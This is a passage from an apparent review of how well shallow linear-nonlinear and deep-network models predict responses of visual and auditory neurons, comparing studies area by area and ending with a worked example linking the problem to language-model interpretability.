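$$r = \sum_s w_s P_s$$

where $P_s$ is the strength of the gratings with a particular angle and stripe width, and the weights $w_s$ make up the neuron's spectral receptive field. V4 neurons responded to a wider range of angles and stripe widths than V1 neurons did, and often preferred two separate angles. The fitted models also predicted that most V4 neurons would prefer natural images or unusual gratings, such as concentric rings, to ordinary straight gratings. David and colleagues concluded that a model of this type was sufficient to describe the general mechanisms of shape selectivity in V4.

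*Spectral receptive fields do not explain tuning for boundary curvature in V4* (Oleskiw, Pasupathy and Bair, 2014) reports that the spectral receptive field model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the responses, or about 10% of the variance. The paper compares this model with an earlier one by Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor, which describes a neuron by the piece of outline it prefers, for example a sharp point at the upper right of a shape. This curvature model represents each shape as a list of four to eight boundary points, each with a curvature and an angle around the shape's centre. It scores each point by how closely it matches the neuron's preference and predicts the response from the highest score. A fuller version also includes the curvature on either side of the point, and its reported correlation was 0.57, or about 32% of the variance.

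Oleskiw and colleagues fitted both models to the same recordings of 109 V4 neurons, made while two macaques viewed 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations. They fitted each model to the responses to three-quarters of the 366 stimuli and tested it on the rest. The spectral model had 153 weights and the fuller curvature model had nine parameters. The spectral model fitted the training data better but did worse on the test data, where its mean correlation was 0.43. The curvature model made better predictions for 77 of the 109 neurons.

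The spectral model also makes a prediction that can be tested without fitting any weights. Rotating an image by 180 degrees does not change the angle or strength of any grating in it, so the model predicts the same response to a shape and its rotated copy. A neuron that prefers a point at the upper right should respond quite differently to the two. For 68 of the neurons, responses to such pairs were about as similar as responses to the same shape at other rotations. In simulated neurons that followed the spectral model, with realistic noise added, responses to the pairs were much more similar than in the real neurons.

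The average scores combine different kinds of neurons. For one neuron that preferred horizontal shapes, the spectral model explained 54% of the variance and the curvature model only 20%. The spectral model did not do better on any of the 20 neurons that the curvature model fitted best. Oleskiw and colleagues suggest that the spectral model suits V4 cells tuned mainly to orientation.

The curvature model's higher score comes partly from what it receives as input. The experimenters had already separated each object from its background and traced its outline, which are difficult parts of vision. The model can't predict a response to a photograph until someone supplies the outlines. In 2007 Charles Cadieu and colleagues published a model that starts from the image and builds curvature out of oriented segments in several stages. It explained about as much variance as the fuller curvature model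 on the same data, so the hand-made description was not essential, but replacing it took extra stages. The assumption that each neuron prefers a single piece of outline may also be too simple. *Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* dropped it, and the fitted neurons combined several parts of a shape, with excitation and inhibition contributing about equally.

### Inferotemporal cortex

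A filter on pixels has little chance of predicting an inferotemporal neuron's responses, because the neuron may respond to the same object at many positions. For example, suppose a neuron responds equally to a light-dark edge at any of three positions in a row of four pixels, $(1,-1,0,0)$, $(0,1,-1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$. Adding the three patterns gives the filter $(1,0,0,-1)$, because the light half of one edge cancels the dark half of its neighbour. The filter's output is 1 for the first and third edges and 0 for the middle one, although the neuron responds to all three.

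Shallow models of this area therefore serve mainly as baselines for deep networks, which predict its neurons much better. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* uses three such baselines. The V1-like model has 86,400 outputs, each a Gabor filter followed by a threshold and local normalization. The V2-like model combines Gabor outputs nonlinearly and averages them over small regions, which gives 24,316 outputs. The third, a version of the HMAX model, has two layers and 4,096 outputs. Even the simplest of the three applies a nonlinear V1 stage before any weighted sum, so a low score for it would mean that V1-like features predict the neurons poorly, and a filter on raw pixels would lack even those features.

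### The auditory pathway

In hearing, the usual shallow model is the spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF), a filter on the recent history of a sound:

$$r(t) = \sum_{\omega,\tau} k(\omega,\tau)\,s(\omega,t-\tau)$$

Here $s(\omega,t-\tau)$ is the strength of frequency band $\omega$ at a time $\tau$ before the present, and $k$ is its weight. An output curve can follow, as in any LN model. One neuron in the zebra finch forebrain tended to fire more when sound between about 2.5 and 7 kHz had occurred 12 milliseconds earlier, and less when it had occurred 18 milliseconds earlier. The two effects oppose each other during a steady sound, so this neuron responds best when a sound begins.

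Computing the strength of each frequency band is already a nonlinear step, which roughly models the inner ear. An STRF is therefore closer to the Fourier power model than to a filter on pixels, and its scores should be compared with that model's.

Natural sounds cause the same estimation problem as photographs, because neighbouring frequency bands tend to be loud together. *Estimating spatio-temporal receptive fields of auditory and visual neurons from their responses* (Theunissen, David and colleagues, 2001) sets out a correction that works for both senses. If $\mathbf{c}$ lists the correlation of each input with the response, and the matrix $C$ holds the correlations of the inputs with one another, the corrected filter is $\mathbf{k} = C^{-1}\mathbf{c}$. For example, if two bands have a correlation of 0.8 and a neuron follows only the first, the response correlates with both, so $\mathbf{c}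 = (1, 0.8)$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives $(1, 0)$. The correction removes the effect of correlations within the stimulus, but the model remains linear in the band strengths.

In 2002, Monty Escabí and Christoph Schreiner estimated the spectrotemporal receptive field (STRF) of each neuron they studied in the cat auditory midbrain, once with each of two synthetic sounds. A linear neuron should have the same STRF for both sounds, and about 60% of the neurons did. Some of the others responded selectively to one of the sounds, and some fired without yielding any STRF. The 60% is the share of neurons that passed a linearity test, so it can't be compared with a share of variance.

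In 2003 Maneesh Sahani and Jennifer Linden used random chords to test STRFs in rodents' primary auditory cortex. They devised the extrapolation to zero noise that Meyer and colleagues later described, and used it to show that STRFs could account for no more than 40% of the stimulus-related response. In 2004 Christian Machens, Michael Wehr and Anthony Zador tested STRFs on natural sounds, including animal calls. They recorded the voltage inside cells in rat auditory cortex, so the spike threshold could not have caused the model's errors. The STRF predicted responses to some sounds well and failed completely on others, and on average it captured 11% of the response power.

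### The thalamic reticular nucleus

Linear-nonlinear (LN) models can become much less accurate before signals reach the cortex. The thalamic reticular nucleus is a sheet of inhibitory cells beside the thalamus. Its visual sector receives signals from the relay cells of the lateral geniculate nucleus and inhibits them in return. Vaingankar, Soto-Sanchez and colleagues (2012), in *Neurons in the thalamic reticular nucleus are selective for diverse and complex visual features*, recorded both kinds of cell in the same anaesthetised cats. For both, they used the same Gaussian white noise, LN fitting method and correction for noise and limited data.

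A single filter explained 60–70% of the explainable variance for 10 relay cells but an average of 21% for 20 reticular cells. Adding a second filter, found with spike-triggered covariance, raised the reticular average to about 30%. A different noise correction gave nearly the same reticular averages, 22% with one filter and 30.6% with two.

Because so much was held constant, this is stronger evidence of a real difference than scores from separate laboratories. But the 20 reticular cells all had a significant second filter, so a single filter describes them incompletely. The average for all reticular cells, including those without a significant second filter, could be higher.

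Reticular cells and many simple cells in V1 receive direct input from the same relay cells, so they are equally far from the eye, yet LN models describe simple cells fairly well. A shallow model's score therefore depends on what the cells do with their input as well as on their distance from the stimulus. Reticular cells often respond to both light and dark at the same place, which a single filter describes poorly.

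### MT neurons and a model that starts from V1

Most neurons in area MT respond to motion in a particular direction. When two crossed gratings drift, the pattern they form, called a plaid, can appear to move in a direction that neither grating follows. Some MT neurons, called component cells, respond whenever either grating moves in their preferred direction. Others, called pattern cells, respond to the direction of the whole plaid, and a linear model applied to the image's pixels cannot reproduce their responses.

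Rust, Mante and colleagues (2006), in *How MT cells analyze the motion of visual patterns*, kept the single weighted sum but applied it to the output of V1 instead of the image. They simulated V1 with 12 units, each tuned to a different direction. If $L_n$ is the weighted sum for unit $n$, its output $V_n$ comes from two divisions:

$$P_n = \frac{L_n^2}{\sum_k L_k^2 + \sigma_1^2}, \qquad V_n = \frac{P_n}{P_n + \sigma_2}$$

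The first division uses the activity of all 12 units, as in Heeger's normalization model. The second uses only the unit's own activity and makes its output level off. The MT neuron then adds the outputs with positive or negative weights, and an exponential curve gives its firing rate:

$$r = A\exp\Big(B\sum_n w_n V_n\Big)$$

The second division helps explain why some MT neurons fire more for a plaid than for their preferred grating at the same total contrast. With $\sigma_1^2 = 6$ and $\sigma_2 = 0.1$, suppose a strong grating gives one unit a weighted sum of 2, while a plaid gives two units a weighted sum of 1 each. After the first division, the grating produces 0.4 and the plaid produces $0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25$. After the second, the grating produces 0.8 and the plaid produces about $0.56 + 0.56 = 1.11$. An MT neuron that weights both units equally therefore fires more for the plaid.

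The full model has 17 parameters: three for V1, 12 weights and two for the final curve. Rust and colleagues fitted them to each of 50 neurons in anaesthetised macaques, using random mixtures of six gratings that changed every 160 milliseconds. They then used the fitted model, unchanged, to predict the same neurons' separately measured responses to single gratings and plaids. The predictions matched the main features of the responses, and the same model covered the whole range from component cells to pattern cells. Pattern cells differed from component cells by receiving excitation from V1 units with a wide range of preferred directions and strong inhibition from units preferring other directions. Holding any part of the V1 stage constant, or removing it, made the fit worse for most neurons.

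Like V4, MT lies beyond V1, yet a single weighted sum of simulated V1 outputs was enough to describe its neurons' responses to these patterns. A separate stage, with three parameters fitted to each neuron, simulated V1, so the weighted sum did not have to. The model resembles a per-layer transcoder, which receives the input to the MLP it imitates, although a transcoder's input is the network's actual activity and the V1 stage here was a simulation adjusted to suit each MT neuron. Rust and colleagues expected similar cascades to help with other neurons too far from the stimulus for conventional models.

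*Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* builds model V2 cells from a weighted sum of V1 inputs identified by anatomical tracing. On average, these model cells respond more strongly to natural textures than V1 cells do, as Freeman found in real V2. The preference was stronger than in Freeman's recordings, perhaps because the model was tested on 97 texture families and the real cells on 15. Matching an average preference is easier than predicting each cell's responses. For MT, *Detailed characterization of neural selectivity in free viewing primates* describes an LN model that takes the horizontal and vertical speed of moving dots as its input. The experimenters supply these speeds, so the model doesn't have to compute motion from the images.

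The success in MT has limits. The stimuli were mixtures of 12 gratings with the same stripe width and drift rate, shown in a single window. Rust and colleagues compared patterns of tuning and did not report a share of explainable variance, so their result can't be compared exactly with the 40% for V1. Their model also leaves out how a neuron combines motion across its receptive field. Richert, Albright and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Complex Structure of Receptive Fields in the Middle Temporal Area*, found that nearly half of their MT neurons did not fit the usual description of one preferred direction in one region. In many, the preferred direction changed from place to place, and some receptive fields had several peaks with gaps between them. *STSBench* describes an MT model for natural videos by Shinji Nishimoto and Jack Gallant that also fits a weighted sum of the outputs of V1-like motion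 filters, but notes that few studies of the motion pathway have used naturalistic stimuli.

### Comparing scores between areas

The figures of 80% for the retina, 40% for V1 and 10% for V4 can't be read as one declining curve, because the studies behind them are too different.

| Recorded from | Shallow model | Stimuli | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral geniculate nucleus, cat | LN | white noise | 60–70% of explainable variance |
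| Reticular nucleus, cat | LN | white noise | 21% of explainable variance |
| V1, macaque | Fourier power | natural movies | 40% of explainable variance |
| V4, macaque | spectral | natural images | correlation 0.32 |
| V4, macaque | spectral | simple shapes | correlation 0.43 |
| V4, macaque | curvature | simple shapes | correlation 0.57 |
| Auditory cortex, rodents | STRF | random chords | at most 40% of stimulus-related power |
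| Auditory cortex, rat | STRF | natural sounds | 11% of response power |

The spectral model's score depends heavily on the experiment. Squaring the two correlations shows that the model explained about 10% of the variance in one study and 18% in the other, although both studies used the same area, the same species and nearly the same model. The two auditory figures differ even more, but one is an upper limit and the other an average.

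Noise can also distort the comparison. If half of the variance in a set of V4 responses were noise, a model with a correlation of 0.32 would capture 10% of the total variance but 20% of the explainable variance. Limited data affect models unequally, since a model with 153 weights needs far more data than one with nine. *Processing of visual statistics of naturalistic videos in macaque visual areas* compares V1 and V4 using the same kind of videos and analysis, and finds drastically different mixtures of neurons at different sites within V4. An average from a few sites may therefore not represent V4 as a whole.

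To compare areas fairly, experimenters would record many neurons in each area of the same species, without selecting them for how well they respond to a favourite stimulus. They would use the same stimuli for every area, varied enough to drive neurons at both ends of the pathway. They would fit the same model from the same input, correct each neuron's score for noise, and extrapolate the scores to unlimited data. They would also fit a second model to each area, using the preceding area's output as input. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the first model's error comes from skipping stages rather than from any greater difficulty in modelling the last stage.

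No published study appears to have done this from the retina to inferotemporal cortex. The reticular nucleus experiment meets several of the conditions, but for only two groups of cells and one artificial stimulus. Kay (2013) covers more of that range, fitting one model to human V1, V2, V3 and V4 with the same 156 stimuli. The model has two nonlinear stages, and cross-validation confirmed that its added components improved predictions instead of fitting noise. Beyond V1, the fitted model generally combined signals over larger regions and relied more on its second stage. Because the measurements came from brain imaging, they don't show how well the model would predict the responses of single neurons.

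## Deep network models of the visual cortex

Rust and colleagues could describe MT neurons with a single weighted sum because they knew enough about V1 to simulate it. Physiologists had no comparable description of the stages before inferotemporal cortex. From 2014 they began to take those stages from artificial networks that computer scientists had trained to recognise objects in photographs. They show the network the same pictures that the animal saw, read out the activity of one layer, and fit a weighted sum of it to each neuron:

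$$\hat r_n(\mathbf{x}) = f\big(\mathbf{w}_n\cdot\boldsymbol{\Phi}_\ell(\mathbf{x}) + b_n\big)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\Phi}_\ell(\mathbf{x})$ lists the activity of layer $\ell$ for image $\mathbf{x}$, and $f$ is an output curve, which many studies leave out. Only the weights $\mathbf{w}_n$ and the constant $b_n$ depend on the neuron. This is an LN model with a network layer in place of the pixels. The network's earlier layers supply the intermediate stages, so the fitted part no longer has to cover the whole pathway.

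### Object recognition and inferotemporal cortex

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in inferotemporal cortex and 128 in V4 while macaques viewed 5,760 images. The images showed objects such as boats, chairs and faces in many positions, sizes and poses, on unrelated backgrounds. Yamins and colleagues then generated thousands of small networks with one to three layers, and measured how well each one sorted the objects into eight categories and how well it predicted the neural responses. Networks that sorted better also predicted better, with a correlation of 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen designs and 0.78 among networks whose designs a search had optimised for sorting. Networks optimised for sorting predicted the neural responses as well as networks optimised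 directly for the neural data.

They then built a larger network with four layers and chose its design using different objects and backgrounds. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median inferotemporal site, almost twice as much as the best of the older models, which included V1-like and V2-like filter banks and HMAX. Each layer of the network predicted inferotemporal cortex better than the layer before it, and the middle layers predicted V4 well. A hypothetical model given every object's correct category predicted the inferotemporal responses less accurately than the network did, so the network was capturing more than category.

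Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, found a similar relation with a different measure. They compared which pairs of images evoke similar activity in 37 models and in human and monkey inferotemporal cortex. The models that were better at recognising objects resembled the cortex more.

Accuracy at the same sites nearly doubled while the fitted part of the model remained a weighted sum. This matters for explaining the decline in scores along the pathway, because it means that much of the older models' error must have come from the features they supplied to that sum. Yamins and colleagues' network was deeper than the fixed filter banks, but it had also been optimised for a task.

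Later studies found that the order of a network's layers roughly follows the order of brain areas. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports that the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half, while the second half better predicted inferotemporal cortex. The best layers had noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for inferotemporal cortex, far higher than other studies report. The V4 figure has a standard deviation of 0.30, which suggests that the correction pushed some values above 1. The order of the layers is therefore more trustworthy than the scores.

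Network layers match visual areas too loosely to be used for counting the stages of visual processing. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compares networks of one design trained on many tasks. V4 usually matched a later layer than V1, but the two areas matched the same layer in an untrained network and in networks trained on a few simple tasks. *A compressed hierarchy for visual form processing in the tree shrew* finds that the fourth and fifth layers of the network AlexNet best explain V2 in the tree shrew, a small mammal related to primates, whereas early layers best explain early visual areas in primates.

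### Several models on the same V1 neurons

Differences in animals, stimuli and scoring weaken comparisons between areas. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues avoided these differences by fitting every model to the same V1 cells (*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, 2019). They recorded 262 neurons while two awake macaques viewed 1,450 photographs and four sets of textures made from them, at 60 milliseconds per image. They kept the 166 neurons for which at least 15% of the response variance was explainable. Their pretrained network was VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

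| Model | Source of the features | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| LN model | none, filter applied to pixels | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | object recognition | 31% |
| Convolutional network, one layer | fitted to the neurons | 34.5% |
| Gabor filter bank with energy terms | designed by hand | 45.6% |
| Convolutional network, three layers | fitted to the neurons | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | object recognition | 51.6% |

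The LN model and the filter bank scored close to the 21% and 40% that David and Gallant had found with movies. The best network predicted 35 percentage points more than the LN model, but the filter bank accounts for 29 of those points. Most of the improvement in V1 therefore came from a nonlinear step that physiologists had described in the 1980s. The best network still failed to predict almost half of the explainable variance.

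That six-point difference was no larger for complex cells than for simple cells, or for sharply tuned cells than for broadly tuned ones. Cadena and colleagues took this as a sign of some general operation and suggested normalization. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* tests that idea on the same 166 neurons. A model with a learned normalization step closed about half the gap between a subunit model and the best network, so normalization, a familiar operation, accounted for part of what the deep network had captured.

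The scores also depended on how the weights were fitted. The fifth layer of VGG-19 predicted 52% of the explainable variance with penalties that favoured a few localised weights, and 33% without those penalties. A layer with good features can therefore score poorly if the weights are fitted badly.

### How many layers V1 needs

Predictions of V1 responses from VGG-19 became more accurate up to the fifth layer and then less accurate. Networks fitted directly to the neurons needed three layers. Cadena and colleagues concluded that the best models of V1 need at least four nonlinear steps.

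Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, modelled V1 with fewer layers. They imaged 29,608 neurons in the V1 of six mice, showed each mouse more than 30,000 natural images, and analysed the 14,504 neurons with reliable responses. An LN model predicted 31% of the explainable variance. Convolutional networks predicted 61% with one layer, 71% with two, and 73% with either three or four. On Cadena and colleagues' monkey data, networks with two and four layers both predicted 56%, while the VGG-19 model, refitted by Du and colleagues, predicted 50%.

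The filters in Du and colleagues' first layer are 25 pixels wide, while VGG-19 uses filters three pixels wide and so needs several layers to cover a V1 receptive field. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement. Du and colleagues also found that letting each neuron pool over a larger area helped shallow networks a good deal. The number of layers at which accuracy levels off therefore depends partly on the chosen network, so it isn't a measure of the number of processing stages in the animal.

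They then shrank the models further. A first layer of 16 filters was enough for all the neurons in a mouse, while the second layer needed about 320 if the neurons shared it. When each neuron had its own second layer, that layer needed an average of only 32 filters in mice and seven in monkeys, with no loss of accuracy. Du and colleagues call these single-neuron networks minimodels. Antolík and colleagues had needed to fit neurons together because they had far fewer images. With enough images, a small model of one neuron can be fit with little data from other neurons.

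High scores in these studies also depend on which neurons researchers include. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) fitted a convolutional network to 355 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques without selecting for reliable responses. The noise-corrected correlation was 0.556 (about 31% of the explainable variance) across all the neurons, and 0.69 (about 48%) among those that fired more than five times a second. Having only 270 images probably lowered both figures, but the difference between them supports Olshausen and Field's complaint that studies of responsive neurons make V1 look better understood than it is.

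Models built on deep features also predict V1 better than V4. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4* found this with trained networks. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses network models of both areas and keeps only neurons whose average responses the model predicts with a correlation above 0.4. In V1, 443 of 453 neurons met this threshold, compared with 205 of 394 in V4. Neither comparison corrects for noise, so less reliable responses in V4 could account for some of the difference.

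### Experiments on the model and then on the animal

A fitted network lets experimenters try far more images than an animal could sit through. Neuroscientists call such a network a digital twin of the recorded neurons. They can also use it to design a stimulus. Starting from noise, they change the image repeatedly in the direction that most increases the predicted response of one neuron,

$$\mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \eta\,\frac{\partial \hat r_n}{\partial \mathbf{x}}$$

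where $\eta$ is a small step size, and then show the result to the animal. This is a harder test than held-out photographs, because the search tends to find images unlike any in the training data and exploits whatever errors the model makes there.

In 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo synthesized images for sites in macaque V4 that drove many of the sites harder than natural images had. They also tried, with partial success, to excite one site while keeping its neighbours quiet. Edgar Walker and colleagues published the same kind of experiment in mouse V1 the same year. For many neurons, the most effective images contained corners, checkerboards and other patterns quite unlike a Gabor filter, and these images drove the neurons better than the best Gabor patterns did.

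Researchers can also test models on whole classes of stimuli that were absent from the training data. Cadena and colleagues trained their networks on one kind of image at a time and found almost no loss of accuracy on another kind, even when they trained on crude textures and tested on photographs. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues published a foundation model of mouse visual cortex, a large network trained on pooled recordings from many animals that needs little new data to fit another mouse. After training on natural videos, it predicted responses to noise patterns and to coherent motion. The retinal networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on white noise had transferred less well to flashes, perhaps because white noise rarely drives the nonlinearities that natural scenes do.

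Success on new stimuli is good evidence that a model computes the right function from image to response, at least over a wider range of images. The visual cortex could still compute that function through different intermediate steps than the model does.

### Testing whether scores identify the architecture

Many network models with very different designs predict brain responses about equally well. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, compared networks on public macaque recordings and found that their prediction scores hardly varied, with standard deviations of 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in inferotemporal cortex. Scores varied more in V1, where networks with a built-in imitation of V1 did better. Either the designs are equally good models of the cortex, or comparing these scores isn't enough to distinguish them.

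Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network whose design they knew. They used six networks, including ordinary convolutional ones, a transformer, and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back into the same layer. Each network served in turn as the "brain", and they compared how well all six designs predicted 3,000 of its units from 3,200 images. The correct design was always among the candidates, usually as a copy trained from a different random start. The test was much easier than one on real brain recordings because there was no noise and no missing time course.

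The correct design had the highest median score for most layers, but a wrong design scored highest for several layers of three of the networks. In one case, the recurrent CORnet-S was the best predictor of ResNet18, which has no recurrence. A physiologist with that result would have concluded that the brain area was recurrent. In other layers, the correct design's lead was not statistically significant.

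Han and colleagues also tried centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole sets of responses without fitting weights. If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds the two networks' responses to one image, with the column means removed,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 1 if one set is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other. Regression is more permissive, since it can take a pattern that accounts for 1% of a network's activity and amplify it until it matches a neuron. With CKA the correct design always came first, but some wrong ones came close. The choice of images changed how well either measure separated the designs.

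Regressing neural responses on network units also tests the match in only one direction. Suppose a network carries three independent features of equal variance and a set of neurons carries only the first. The network predicts the neurons perfectly, but the neurons predict only a third of the network's variance. In 2025 Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reported this kind of asymmetry under the name reverse predictivity. Units in object-recognition networks predicted macaque inferotemporal neurons much better than the neurons predicted the units. Recordings cover a small sample of neurons, which makes it harder to predict the units from them. Even so, a high score for predicting neurons doesn't show how much of the network has any counterpart in the brain.

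These results weaken the case for inferring a mechanism from a score, but researchers can still use scores to rule out networks that fit badly, and in Han and colleagues' test the correct network scored highest more often than not. Choosing between close competitors requires other evidence, such as recordings from the intermediate cells, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had for the retina. With a language model, researchers can inspect and alter every unit of the network they are trying to explain.

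### Compact models of V4

Even a correct network with millions of parameters would be hard to learn from. In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) set out to find how small a model of a V4 neuron could be. *Nature* published the final version on 25 February 2026, according to Samuel Diamond's news release for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory.

The researchers first made the model larger. Over 44 sessions, they recorded about 50 V4 neurons at a time while showing three macaques about 78,000 different images. They fed the middle layer of ResNet50, an object-recognition network, into a group of smaller networks fitted to the V4 responses, and averaged the outputs. This ensemble had 60 million parameters and predicted 60% of the explainable variance of the median neuron in held-out sessions, compared with 45% for a weighted sum of ResNet50's features.

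Next they compressed the ensemble separately for each neuron, using distillation and then pruning. For distillation, they trained a network with five layers of 100 filters to copy the ensemble's predicted responses to 12 million images. They then pruned the filters that contributed least and retrained what was left, stopping when accuracy had dropped by 5% relative to the ensemble. The ensemble had about 150,000 filters. The median compact model had 164, with about 5,000 times fewer parameters than the ensemble, and still predicted 55% of the explainable variance. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the compressed model has 10,000 variables.

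The small network could not have been found without the large one. When Cowley and colleagues trained the five-layer network directly on the recordings, it overfitted and predicted only 11% of the explainable variance. The architecture could represent the neuron's responses, but the recordings were too limited and noisy to train it directly. Some simple models in the older literature may have scored low for the same reason.

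Cowley and colleagues tested the compact models on 78 neurons in later sessions. Images synthesized to excite a neuron evoked about 2.5 times its average response to ordinary photographs. The best of 500,000 photographs, chosen by the same model, evoked about 2.4 times the average, although the model had predicted a clear advantage for the synthesized images. So the models overestimated responses to images far from natural ones. Small, hard-to-see changes to a photograph raised responses by 84% or lowered them by 33% on average, in the direction the models predicted.

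The compact models had many filters in their first three layers and few in their last two. The filters in the first three layers were similar across neurons, while the later ones differed. A single set of 50 filters in each of the first three layers worked for almost all the neurons, and ten per layer were enough to outperform ResNet50. Cowley and colleagues call the narrowing after the third layer a consolidation step and propose that it determines which stimuli a V4 neuron responds to most strongly.

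One model responded to small dots but not large ones, even though none of its filters detected dots. Four filters in the third layer each detected one curved corner of an outline. With a small dot, their outputs overlapped and added up. With a large dot, the corners were too far apart for the outputs to overlap, and two other filters that detected long edges suppressed the response. Removing one fourth-layer filter abolished the preference for dot size, whereas removing 40 of the 54 third-layer filters barely affected it.

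This is a specific hypothesis about a V4 neuron that a person can follow and an experimenter can test. So far, though, experimenters have tested only its predictions of the neuron's output, and Han and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that cells in V1 and V2 carry the intermediate signals. The smaller models show that modeling V4 doesn't require a large model, but they do not support a single-layer model that starts from the image, because they were reduced only in width and kept all five layers.

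### Sparse features in networks and brains

Researchers have also tried to make these networks readable with sparse dictionaries, an approach based on superposition. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in both artificial networks and the brain. They scored a direction in activity space by how similar its five most activating images looked. In an early layer of ResNet50, directions found by clustering scored higher than single units and higher than the features of a small sparse autoencoder. They report that the advantage over single units largely held in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. This result is consistent with superposition in the brain but does not establish it, because other forms of mixed coding would also make directions more readable than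 neurons.

Others have applied sparse autoencoders to neural data more directly. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes a method that splits a neuron's activity into a few brief response shapes and finds when each occurs and how large it is. In dopamine neurons, the method separated the response to how noticeable an event was from the response to its value. Ba asks whether these components are the true ones, since they could reconstruct the activity well even if they were not.

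Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, instead put an SAE inside a transformer that decodes what a mouse is seeing from activity in its visual cortex. Adding the SAE lowered accuracy at identifying a grating's direction from about 45% to just above 40%. The typical SAE feature was active for 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for the transformer's own units. Because these features come from the transformer, they are evidence about the cortex only to the extent that the transformer mirrors it.

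Superposition could also distort the comparison between networks and brains. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) starts with the strictest comparison, which pairs units one to one. If one system has a unit for a single feature and the other has a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others, the correlation between the two units is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, even though both systems represent the same features.

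A weighted sum can undo some mixing of features, but not when there are more features than units. Suppose two units represent three features as vectors 120 degrees apart, $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, with at most one feature active at a time. The vectors add up to zero, so if a weighted sum of the units is zero when no feature is active, its outputs for the three features also add up to zero, and it can't respond to the first feature alone. An SAE feature with the filter $(1, 0)$ computes $1$, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ for the three features, and its ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0. A weighted sum can therefore easily predict a brain region that carries only the first feature from the SAE, but can't predict it exactly from the two units.

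Longon and colleagues trained SAEs on late layers of ResNet50 and a vision transformer, without using any brain data. They then used the SAE features to predict brain-imaging responses in higher visual areas of four people who had viewed 10,000 photographs. In one person, the SAE features scored 13.9% higher than the network's own units for ResNet50 and 3.5% higher for the transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns.

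Longon and colleagues compared two copies of the same network, trained from different random starts, by pairing units one to one. In ResNet50, replacing the units with SAE features made an intermediate layer match less well and a deep layer match better. In the transformer, both layers matched better, and the deeper one gained more. They suggest that deep layers hold more complex and rarer features, which are more likely to be in superposition. Two layers per network are too few to establish a trend, but the results run opposite to the simple expectation that sparse tools become less useful with depth.

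They also found that when SAE features were both the predictors and the targets of a regression, one copy of a network generally predicted the other worse than it did with the original units, probably because the errors of the two SAEs added up. They acknowledge that an SAE might raise a score by constructing new nonlinear features instead of recovering ones the network already had.

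## Why a shallow model loses accuracy with depth, and what that predicts for language models

When an LN model predicts V4 responses poorly, the cause could be noise, too little data or the stages the model skips. A worked example has no noise and no limit on data, so it can isolate the effect of the skipped stages.

### A unit that multiplies its inputs

Let a deep unit output the product of its inputs:

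$$y = x_1x_2\cdots x_n$$

The inputs are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the output also has mean 0 and variance 1. A tree of pairwise products computes the output in stages. With eight inputs, the first stage produces four products, the second multiplies those in pairs to give two, and the third multiplies the last two.

Two inputs are enough to show what a single filter misses. Write $s = x_1 + x_2$ and $d = x_1 - x_2$, so that

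$$x_1x_2 = \frac{s^2 - d^2}{4}$$

An LN model with equal weights uses only $s$. Because $d$ is independent of $s$ and has variance 2, the model's best prediction replaces $d^2$ with its average, 2, which gives $(s^2-2)/4$. This prediction has variance 0.5, so the model explains half of the output's variance.

For $n$ inputs, take any filter $\mathbf{w}$ of length 1 and let $t = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. The best output curve is the average of $y$ at each value of $t$. Once $t$ is known, each input is $x_i = w_i t + z_i$, where the remainders $z_i$ are normal, independent of $t$, and have covariance $-w_iw_j$ for any two different inputs. To find the average, multiply out the $n$ brackets. The average of a product of normal variables is a sum over all the ways of pairing them off, so each remaining term contains a factor $w_it$ for every unpaired input and $-w_iw_j$ for every pair. Every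 term therefore contains all the weights exactly once:

$$E[y\mid t] = \Big(\prod_i w_i\Big)\,\text{He}_n(t)$$

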